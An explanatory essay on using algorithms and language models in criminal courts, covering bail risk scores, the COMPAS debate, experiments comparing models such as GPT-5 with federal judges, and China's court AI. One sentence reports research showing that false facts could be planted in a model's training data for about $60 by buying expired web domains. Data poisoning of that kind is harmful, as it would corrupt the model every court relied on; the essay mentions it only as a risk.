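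That comparison supports using a match as a lead, as detectives use a tip from the public, but not arresting someone on the match alone. The police in Detroit also used a witness to confirm the software's match, rather than choosing between the two. A defence lawyer can ask a witness how far away she stood and whether the street was dark. To challenge a search in the same way, the lawyer needs the original image and the full list of candidates, which Eurasia Review's article recommends that police and prosecutors keep. In Robert Williams's case, that list would have shown eight results ranked above him.

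## Bail decisions by judges and by algorithms

When the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge soon decides whether that person will wait for trial at home or in jail. In most places, the judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will commit a crime before then. She is not supposed to consider guilt. Statistical programs can also make these predictions, and courts have records on huge numbers of earlier defendants. The statistical evidence for replacing judges with machines is therefore stronger for bail than for any other decision in a criminal case.

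A judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, require money first, or refuse release. *Psychological AI* points out that requiring money often means jail for people too poor to pay.

### What a bail score predicts

Judges in many American courts see a risk score before they decide on bail. One of the best-known tools is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which uses nine factors, mostly about the defendant's criminal record. Age is the only demographic factor, so the tool does not use race or sex. It produces a score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate formula then combines these forecasts with the local authorities' choices about how much risk to tolerate, and produces a recommendation.

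Most of these tools are simpler than the term "artificial intelligence" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, found that most use old statistical methods. The only advanced machine learning system it identified in use belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board.

Studies of six tools used before trial found that when one released defendant who got into trouble and one who did not are picked at random, the tool gives the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time. A perfect tool would always do so, and a useless one would do so half the time. The scores are therefore informative, but the tools rank the wrong person as the greater risk in about three of every ten such pairs.

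That may still be better than a judge. Whether it is depends on how well judges rank the same people.

### Re-ranking eight defendants

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a judge sees eight defendants in a morning and sends three to jail. A program has estimated each person's chance of missing court if released.

| Defendant | Current charge | Chance of missing court | Judge's decision |
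|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shoplifting | 70% | Release |
| B | Burglary | 40% | Jail |
| C | Drug possession | 40% | Release |
| D | Assault | 20% | Jail |
| E | Fare evasion | 20% | Release |
| F | Robbery | 10% | Jail |
| G | Trespass | 10% | Release |
| H | Vandalism | 10% | Release |

The judge has jailed the people with the most serious charges. Adding up the chances for the five she released gives an average of 1.5 missed court dates. Jailing the three people with the highest estimates (A, B and C) instead would lower the average to 0.7. Jailing only A and releasing the other seven would keep the average at 1.5, with one person in jail instead of three.

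Re-ranking defendants can therefore reduce missed court dates without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed without increasing missed court dates, solely by changing which defendants are jailed.

But the calculation relies on the program's estimates for B, D and F, whom the judge jailed. Perhaps F asked his brother in open court to book him a flight. The judge would then know that F's real risk was far above 10%, while the program's estimate would be based only on his age and record.

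### The missing outcomes

Nobody can check who was right about F, because he was not released and never had the chance to miss court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They know the outcomes only for the people judges released, and judges did not choose those people at random.

A simple way to estimate how a detained defendant would have behaved if released is to look at released people with the same age and record. This works only if judges learn nothing useful in the courtroom. If judges detain people partly because of warning signs missing from the records, the detained people are more dangerous than released people with the same age and record, and a program that would release them looks better than it is.

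In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) note that the same gap often hampers attempts to measure whether an algorithm discriminates. They had to develop new methods to get around it.

### New York's judges against an algorithm

The most impressive results for algorithms come from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of New York City, where state law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. This makes it fairer to compare judges with algorithms on bail than on sentencing. Judges may also consider retribution or remorse when sentencing, so a program that predicted reoffending better would not necessarily choose better sentences.

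Between 2008 and 2013 the city's judges made bail decisions about 758,027 defendants, according to an earlier version of the study (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a program on 443,751 of these cases and tested it on 110,938 others. The program used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. It combined many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the defendant. Each new tree concentrated on the cases that the earlier ones had predicted worst.

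Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest. Of those released, 56% failed to appear in court and 63% were arrested for another crime, which suggests that the judges didn't know of anything that made these defendants less risky.

To compare the program with judges without guessing at missing outcomes, the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The method went as follows:

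1. Take the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, who let 82.9% of defendants go. Their outcomes are all known.
2. The next fifth of judges jailed another 6.6% of defendants. Let the program choose the same number of additional people to jail from the lenient judges' released group.
3. Remove those people and count how many of the rest failed to appear.
4. Compare the result with what the stricter judges achieved.

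The stricter judges reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. The program would have reduced them by 20.1%, or matched the judges' reduction by jailing only another 2.8% of defendants. The additional people the judges jailed could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

This is strong evidence that many judges ranked defendants badly. The method's one weakness is that the most lenient judges might have been unusually good at spotting hidden dangers, in which case the program would have benefited from their skill. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none.

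The study's best-known results come from having the program re-rank all defendants, including those whom even lenient judges had jailed. The program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The researchers had to estimate what jailed people would have done if released, using similar people who had been free, so these figures are less reliable than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. The program still produced gains under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have known.

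"Crime" is also a misleading word for the main outcome, which was failure to appear in court. That includes someone who oversleeps on the day of his hearing, but not someone who commits a burglary and still turns up for court. When the researchers checked other outcomes, they found that their program would have reduced violent crime too, even though they had not trained it to predict violence. It could also have reduced the proportion of black and Hispanic people in jail.

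New York's judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. The program therefore beat judges who had some statistical help. A simulation for 40 large urban counties across the country showed a similar but smaller benefit, with either crime reduced by 18.8% or jailing reduced by 24.5%.

They wrote that programs would "surely" serve as decision aids in practice, and that judges might not follow them. They did not conclude that courts should hand over the decision. Their figures describe what the program could achieve if judges always followed it, which is a useful upper limit but not a forecast for a real court.

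### Where judges go wrong

Judges in the study gave too much weight to the current charge, like the hypothetical judge who jailed F for robbery and released A. They were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious.

The researchers also trained a second program to predict what judges would decide, without using data on what defendants went on to do. The program had none of the information that a judge gets from seeing the defendant, yet it did better than the judges. When judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of a defendant's appearance or their own mood, they made worse decisions on average.

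Judges who follow regular patterns may already resemble algorithms. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 bail hearings before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They tried to describe each magistrate's decisions with a short decision tree. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions.

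However, the researchers had first removed about 18% of the cases, which none of their good models could predict. They read a sample of 100 of these and found a good explanation for each. Some forms contained errors, and some defendants had cases in other counties that did not appear in the data. Sometimes the magistrate knew something the database left out. For example, two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, but one attack was much more violent, and the magistrate treated them differently.

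The removed cases are arguably the ones where a judge is most useful. A magistrate who follows a formula in four cases out of five, and departs from it when the file is wrong or the facts are unusual, does roughly what supporters of human review want. The study did not cover what defendants did after release, so it cannot be used to judge whether the formulas were any good.

The magistrates also followed different formulas. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in her own earlier case 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all the cases, and two people refusing at random at that rate would agree more often, about 71% of the time, so the matched cases may not have been typical. In New York, the strictest fifth of judges jailed 39% of defendants and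 the most lenient fifth jailed 17%, although they saw similar people.

This inconsistency is a serious argument for automation. Defendants cannot control which judge is on duty, and a program would at least produce the same decision for two identical defendants.

### When judges override the score

Most courts that use risk scores let judges override them. An override improves a decision if the judge has relevant information that the program lacks, and worsens it if she reacts to something irrelevant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines which happens more often.

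The researchers compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made if it had released the same number of people. Otherwise, a strict judge would seem more accurate than a lenient one because people in jail cannot miss court. As in New York, differences in leniency between judges who saw similar cases helped the researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

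About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better.

To find out what the better judges knew, the researchers collected extra details from case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, whether the crime had aggravating circumstances, and what a court officer had recommended. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, adding these details to a model improved its predictions of the better judges' decisions, which suggests that those judges were using such information. The same details made its predictions of the other judges' decisions worse.

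The good judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address. Such an address turned out to be a poor predictor of who would cause trouble, though jailing these people seems sensible because they have somewhere to go.

The study included only 62 judges, so the successful 10% is about six people. Their success supports taking the power to override away from most judges more than removing judges altogether, since a court that relied on the algorithm alone would lose what those six contributed. A court could try to identify its best judges and let only them override. It could also record aggravating circumstances in a form the program can use, so that what the good judges noticed would benefit every defendant. Neither approach would help with a fact that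 nobody had thought to record.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge's reputation. If a judge releases a man who then attacks someone, she can tell reporters that the official tool advised it. Jailing someone who would have returned to court causes no comparable scandal, because nobody can prove that he would have returned. A recommendation can correct the resulting bias towards jail, but only by letting the judge share the blame with a program that cannot be held accountable.

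### The trial in Dane County

None of these studies shows what happens when a court starts giving judges a score. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) dates the trial to a 30-month period between 2017 and 2019. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation before the hearing. In the rest, the researchers calculated the recommendation but withheld it from the judge.

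In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying anything in advance.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
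| Tool recommended cash bail, judge did not require it | 21% | 17% |
| Tool recommended no cash bail, judge required it | 9% | 7% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges agreed with the tool in three-quarters of cases when they saw its recommendation (right-hand column) and in 70% when they did not (left-hand column). Seeing the recommendation changed the result in roughly one extra case out of 18, and it hardly affected how many people had to pay.

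The more important question is whether the judges' decisions improved. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then got into trouble, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but the random assignment makes an indirect comparison possible.

Suppose that each group had 1,000 defendants, that judges saw the score only for the second group, and that they required cash bail from 250 people in each. If 130 of the people released in the first group got into trouble and 120 in the second, the judges who saw the score released ten fewer people who got into trouble. The two groups should contain the same number of potential troublemakers, because defendants were assigned to them at random. The judges who saw the score must therefore have required bail from ten more potential troublemakers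 and ten fewer people who would have behaved well. That makes 20 fewer errors in all, although nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with.

In the real trial, seeing the score made no significant difference to how well judges decided who needed cash bail, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

They also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have required cash bail unnecessarily much more often than the judges did, particularly for non-white defendants. When they gave the same facts to Llama3, a language model, it was also harsher than the judges. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had suggested that the tool's recommendations might be too severe.

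A randomised trial is better evidence than a simulation for how a score affects decisions in a working court. But this trial covers only one county and one tool, and the researchers describe their analysis of the interim data as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final results.

### Why the studies disagree

In New York a program would have outperformed the judges, and in Wisconsin the judges outperformed a program. Both results can be right.

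The difference between the programs is probably only a small part of the explanation. New York's program learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases and could combine facts in complicated ways, while the PSA adds up nine factors with rounded weights. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that an ordinary statistical model would also have beaten New York's judges, although the machine learning program's gain was 25% larger than that model's.

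Strictness probably matters more. In New York, the researchers made the program jail the same share of people as the judges, so they tested only whether it chose the right ones. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges required it in about 25%. A tool that is harsher than the judges will produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants better. The trial therefore shows that the tool's recommendations were worse than the judges' decisions, but not that its ranking was worse. Local officials could have made the recommendations more lenient without changing the forecasts.

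The comparison also depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that when the outcome was missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly preferable to the tool alone if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. With less weight on unnecessary bail, the result was unclear. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary bail counted only about a third as much as a new violent crime. This is partly because only about 5% of the cases led to new violent crime, so most of the tool's recommendations for cash bail were bound to look unnecessary by that measure. The tool was not clearly preferable at any weighting they tried.

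Other research falls between New York's large simulated gains and the lack of improvement in Wisconsin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a combined analysis of 22 studies that linked risk tools to moderately less imprisonment and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They also describe another analysis of New York's data, in which Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing those judges' decisions where they erred would have improved results, but whether to replace every decision depended on how one weighed the errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most, and they found little sign that judges rely too much on the scores.

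Sentencing in Virginia helps to explain the modest effects. In 2003 the state introduced a score meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac, whose study the review summarises, estimated that if judges had always followed the score, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been imprisoned, with slightly more reoffending. Judges often departed from it, and its influence declined over the years. When they did depart from it, they tended to give black offenders longer sentences, even after allowing for other differences. Judges therefore showed the opposite of the automation bias seen in some facial recognition cases, but this did not make the system fairer.

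### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

The most heated argument about risk scores is about COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables. According to *Psychological AI*, courts have consulted it about more than a million defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

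Both statements can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, rearrested | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People never rearrested | 50 | 80 |
| Of those, wrongly labelled high risk | 20 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get it. Better programming can't remove this conflict while the groups' rearrest rates differ, unless the program makes perfect predictions. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. If the police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, the difference in rearrest rates is partly due to enforcement.

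Critics also said that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained people recruited online. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* tested this and found that people did roughly as well as such tools when they had only a few facts about each offender. With more information, like that available to a judge, the tools did better than the people. Extra detail seems to help a program more than it helps a person who has to weigh it in her head.

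A Wisconsin judge used a COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis, who argued in court that he could not challenge a secret calculation. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and required that they receive written warnings about its limits. The court relied on judges to protect defendants from faulty scores, but judges who cannot see how the program works have little means of noticing a fault.

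Manchanda and colleagues think courts should use only tools whose formulas are public. They say most tools' formulas already are, and that simple formulas predict no worse than secret ones. Publishing the formula would have addressed much of Loomis's complaint. People would still have to choose which kind of equality they want, but they could use the numbers to debate that choice.

### How much risk justifies jail

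Each of these programs needs a cut-off, a level of risk above which the court jails the defendant. Data alone cannot determine the cut-off, because it depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who then fails to appear or commits a crime.

Let *w* be the harm of an unnecessary detention divided by the harm of a mistaken release, and let *p* be the chance that the defendant will get into trouble. Jailing him risks a harm of *w* × (1 − *p*), and releasing him risks a harm of *p*. Jail is the less harmful choice only when

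*p* > *w* ÷ (1 + *w*)

If a mistaken release and a needless jailing are equally bad, the cut-off is a 50% risk. Someone who thinks a mistaken release is four times as bad would jail anyone with a risk above 20%. Someone who thinks a needless jailing is ten times as bad would set the cut-off at 91%. Even the riskiest 1% of New York's defendants had an average predicted risk of only 63%, so on that view the city should have released most of them and nearly everyone else. The simulated reduction in crime "with no change in jailing" assumes that New York was already jailing roughly the right number of people.

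The outcome that detention prevents matters as much as the ratio. Two months in jail may be justified to prevent a murder but is hard to defend as a way to prevent a missed appointment. A single score for both outcomes hides this difference, as does a program that predicts one when the court cares about the other.

Some people would reject the formula altogether. They would say that the state may not jail a person awaiting trial, who has not been convicted, for what people with similar records tend to do. Even in New York's riskiest group, 44% of the people whom judges released came to court. A more accurate program would make that share smaller, but it would still jail some people who would have come to court, and neither they nor the court could ever prove it.

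Judges also set a cut-off, usually without stating it, and in New York the strictest judges jailed more than twice as many people as the most lenient. A legislature that adopted a program would have to state its cut-off, and voters could see how many people their representatives were willing to jail needlessly to prevent one crime.

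## Language models and court systems as judges

A bail score is a number calculated from a few facts about a defendant. The tools that produce these scores can't interpret a witness statement or explain why one precedent applies rather than another. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can at least attempt both. Given the case file, the relevant law and each side's arguments, a model will write a reasoned ruling that can be hard to tell from a judge's.

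Many American judges already use AI for smaller jobs. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey sent to a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 responded in December 2025. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 5.4% did so daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

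Higher courts are wary of judges using AI. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI to help with his work on an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Several experiments have tested what would happen if AI did replace that judgment.

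### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment used four versions of the case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

The judges reacted to the defendant's character and ignored the precedent, whereas anyone who followed the law alone would do the opposite. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports how 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same case.

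| | Did precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy for the defendant affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes |
| 91 law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No |

The original study, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), found that judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more.

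The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. A common objection to machines is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Posner argued this in a 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The objection is weaker if the same was true of these judges, as it apparently was.

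In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it explicitly to consider sympathy. Its answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The paper includes a summary of these results written by another language model, Claude. The summary suggested that a strict machine could be valuable where emotion might cloud a judge's view of a clear rule. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

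### A car accident and newer models

Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in a 2026 paper, *Silicon Formalism*, this time using an experiment on 61 federal judges. In the experiment's case, two people from one state have a car accident in another, and one sues in a third state. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

Wyoming's courts use a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's courts use a standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and whether the person suing or the person being sued was more sympathetic.

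Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the paper, gives the share of decisions that followed the law.

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

If half the cases arose in each state, a program that always chose the law of the accident's location would also score 50%, so the weakest models and the judges did no better than someone unaware of South Dakota's approach. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which were released within months of each other, is a reason not to judge this technology by any one model.

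Two details make the judges' results look less bad. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account with fuller results, notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the law's form from the effect of its content, so judges may have disliked one state's answer rather than struggled with its standard. Also, the "correct" answer in South Dakota is only the researchers' reading of a standard that leaves judges some freedom.

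The larger experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), also undermines the claim that sympathy sways judges. Klerman and Spamann gave judges 50 minutes with realistic materials and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The popular account of this research, that language models follow the law while judges are swayed by sympathy, rests on 31 judges and one unusual case.

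### Whether following the law more closely is better

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. The law students applied the law as strictly as the model did, and Posner asked his lecture audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

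An example from a Kenyan survey illustrates his point. To prevent injuries to shoppers, a rule makes it an offence to ride a bodaboda (a bicycle or motorcycle taxi) in a shopping mall. Suppose a guard rides one slowly through the empty mall at night to reach a man having a heart attack. The guard has broken the rule, but few people would want a court to punish him.

The experiments offer little support for the idea that judges depart from the law in cases like his. In the car accident case, the judges' decisions matched the law about as often as a coin toss would and did not favour the sympathetic party, so it is hard to see what justice their departures served. In the war crimes case, they did respond to the defendant, but it isn't obviously wise to treat a likeable man better than an unlikeable one who did the same thing. Students may also follow precedent because their exams reward it,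 in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they would decide real cases.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how three language models, members of the public, and legal professionals, including judges, weigh legal rules against justice in individual cases. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two considerations. The models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

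This is stronger evidence than the two small experiments, although the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are not the newest. It also shows that discretion would move to the person who writes the model's instructions. If a model does whichever of the two its instructions mention, that person decides how merciful the court will be. The programmers who wrote code for the speed limit had similar discretion.

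### Sentences, verdicts and reasonable conduct

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tested models on criminal sentencing. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, it used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. The paper infers that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

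A model can be closer than individual judges to the average sentence and still be further from the sentence the offender deserves. Suppose five judges would give the same burglar 6, 12, 18, 30 and 54 months. The average is 24 months, and the judges miss it by 14.4 months on average. A model that gives 30 months misses it by only 6, so it looks much more accurate. But if the burglar deserved 12 months, the model is wrong by 18 months, while the judges are still wrong by 14.4 months on average. If judges as a group are too harsh, a model that imitates them will be too harsh every time.

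The result is still a good argument about consistency. In this example, the burglar's sentence depends mostly on which judge he gets, and a model could end that. Manchanda and colleagues found that bail magistrates in Texas also differed widely from one another. The researchers insist, however, that people must remain available when the data are wrong or the circumstances are unusual.

In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, language models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for human participants. Both were biased against white defendants. The models were also more likely to judge defendants guilty when the victim had reported the crime quickly, a factor that hardly affected the human participants. Because the cases were invented, there were no correct verdicts to show whether the models or the people were more accurate.

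Much of the law that governs police depends on whether someone behaved reasonably, which is a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about reasonableness, from various areas of law, to 26 models and to people. The models generally answered as people did, but their answers varied less, and they sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did. The government is always a party in a criminal court, so even a slight bias towards it would be a serious and consistent defect.

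### Disagreements over reliability

Critics doubt that good average results are enough. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by James Grimmelmann and colleagues, examines proposals to let models interpret contracts and statutes, and concludes that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. It argues that the supporters' experimental results are brittle and frequently arbitrary, and that their methods may not measure what supporters say they measure. For example, it is unclear whether a model's answer about what "landscaping" means reflects how people use the word.

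Legal scholar Jonathan Choi reached a similar conclusion in 2025, calling off-the-shelf models unreliable judges. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses his data to challenge that conclusion. Three leading models differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, similar to the typical person's difference of 21 to 23 points. The models also disagreed with each other less than people did.

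A language model is about as good as one random member of the public at guessing what the public thinks. But a court that wants to know what people in general understand by a word can ask many people, and the average of 100 randomly chosen people would typically be off by only about two points.

On some questions, the models disagree widely. Rizner and Krzus, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five leading systems about whether a company should break a contract when paying compensation would be cheaper than honoring it. On identical cases, the systems' rates of recommending a breach differed by up to 96 percentage points. Rizner concludes that choosing a model is now "an exercise of legal judgment". He works for a company that sells legal software, so he has an interest in lawyers choosing carefully, but the size of the gap supports his conclusion.

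A country that automated its courts would have to pick a model, which would be like appointing one judge to hear every case. Tampering would also be more rewarding, because a corrupted model would affect every courtroom, while a bribe affects only one. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes a panel where a speaker cited research by computer scientists at Google suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60, for example by buying expired web domains.

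### China's courts

China has done the most to put AI into working courts. Its courts handle tens of millions of cases a year, and they use AI to find similar earlier cases and draft routine parts of judgments. In Shanghai, software checks the evidence in criminal cases for gaps and contradictions. In 2024, a court in Shenzhen introduced a language model that helps judges with cases from filing to judgment.

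Some courts also use deviation warnings, in which a program compares a judge's draft ruling with the results of similar cases and alerts her if they differ too much. For example, if people who stole a certain amount usually got six months and the draft gives 18 months, the judge gets a warning, which her superiors may also see. This reverses human review, because the program is checking the judge's decision.

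A December 2022 opinion from the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, formally limits AI to supporting judges' decisions. AI may not decide cases in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Its output is for reference only, and judges may decline AI assistance and remain responsible for their decisions.

It is harder to say how much freedom judges have in practice. A few months before the opinion, the South China Morning Post reported that a judge who rejected the system's recommendation had to explain why in writing. This is a modest demand, and it might deter a judge who had taken a bribe or not read the file. But agreeing requires no explanation, so a judge with a heavy caseload who wants a promotion has a strong incentive to agree, and her signature is then weak evidence that she made the decision herself.

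There is little evidence on results. A senior court official claimed that the technology had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third, but there has been no independent test comparable to the bail trial in Wisconsin. The American scholars Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues, who studied the programme in 2021, found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. They also thought the programme might reduce judges' authority.

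Deviation warnings could create the feedback loop that Devins and colleagues feared, in which a program influences decisions that then become its new data. A court that had been too harsh on petty theft for ten years would get warnings when it tried to be more lenient.

### Estonia's robot judge

Estonia is supposed to have gone further than China. The French account of the GPT-5 experiment repeats the common claim that Estonia launched a robot judge in 2019 to decide disputes of less than €7,000, with a right of appeal to a human judge.

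Estonia was not developing an AI judge, despite a story to the contrary that spread from an article in the American magazine Wired. In February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice denied that it was developing one for small claims or any other court procedure, and said that the public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition to have one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

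Posner thinks that machines could gain ground in private arbitration before they do in courts, and the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for settling disputes. People who use arbitration have at least agreed to it. Vos made such agreement a condition for machine decisions in England, and criminal defendants can rarely meet that condition.

### Objections that don't depend on accuracy

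Some people would still want a human judge even if a model made no more mistakes than a human would. In 2020, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined whether people have a right to a human decision. He considered four grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harm to others. He concluded that none of them justified a general right to a human decision, and preferred a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision.

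A forecast is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the defendants given a 30% risk of missing court do miss it. Calibration works as a test for bail decisions, but it is much less useful for sentences, because no later event can prove a sentence right or wrong. Huq's alternative is therefore weakest for decisions such as sentencing, which people most want a human to make.

In 2019, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued for keeping human judges regardless of how well a machine might decide cases. They said that in a democracy, anyone who judges others should also be subject to judgment. A judge who sends a man to prison could be imprisoned for the same crime, and a juror could become a defendant, but a model is not subject to the law it applies.

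This equality may be mostly theoretical, since a well-paid judge will probably never face a charge of fare evasion or wait in jail because she can't afford bail. But she can lose her post, she has to live in the society her rulings help to shape, and other people can hold her to what she decided. Posner made a similar point about very close cases in a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, saying he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

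Defendants also want someone to listen to them. Research on courts has repeatedly found that people accept a ruling more readily, even when they lose, if they feel that they had their say and that the judge took them seriously. A model can process every word of a defendant's statement without the time pressure on a magistrate who has 60 files to finish. Whether that counts as listening depends partly on what the defendant wants. A model may be good enough for a defendant who wants the court to consider his story, but a better model won't help one who wants another person to understand what happened to him.

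### What people say about AI judges

In two experiments by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, members of the public rated legal proceedings and considered human judges fairer than AI ones. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and when people could understand its decision. The gap came more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it would not let someone speak. Much of the public's resistance might therefore fade if people came to believe that AI judges did the job well.

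*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* presents contrary evidence. In a series of experiments, the more a court relied on AI, the less its ruling felt like law to people who read about it, and the less moral authority they gave it. The same was true of legislatures and statutes. Kolt expects similar problems for any theory of law that bases the legitimacy of courts on their human origins.

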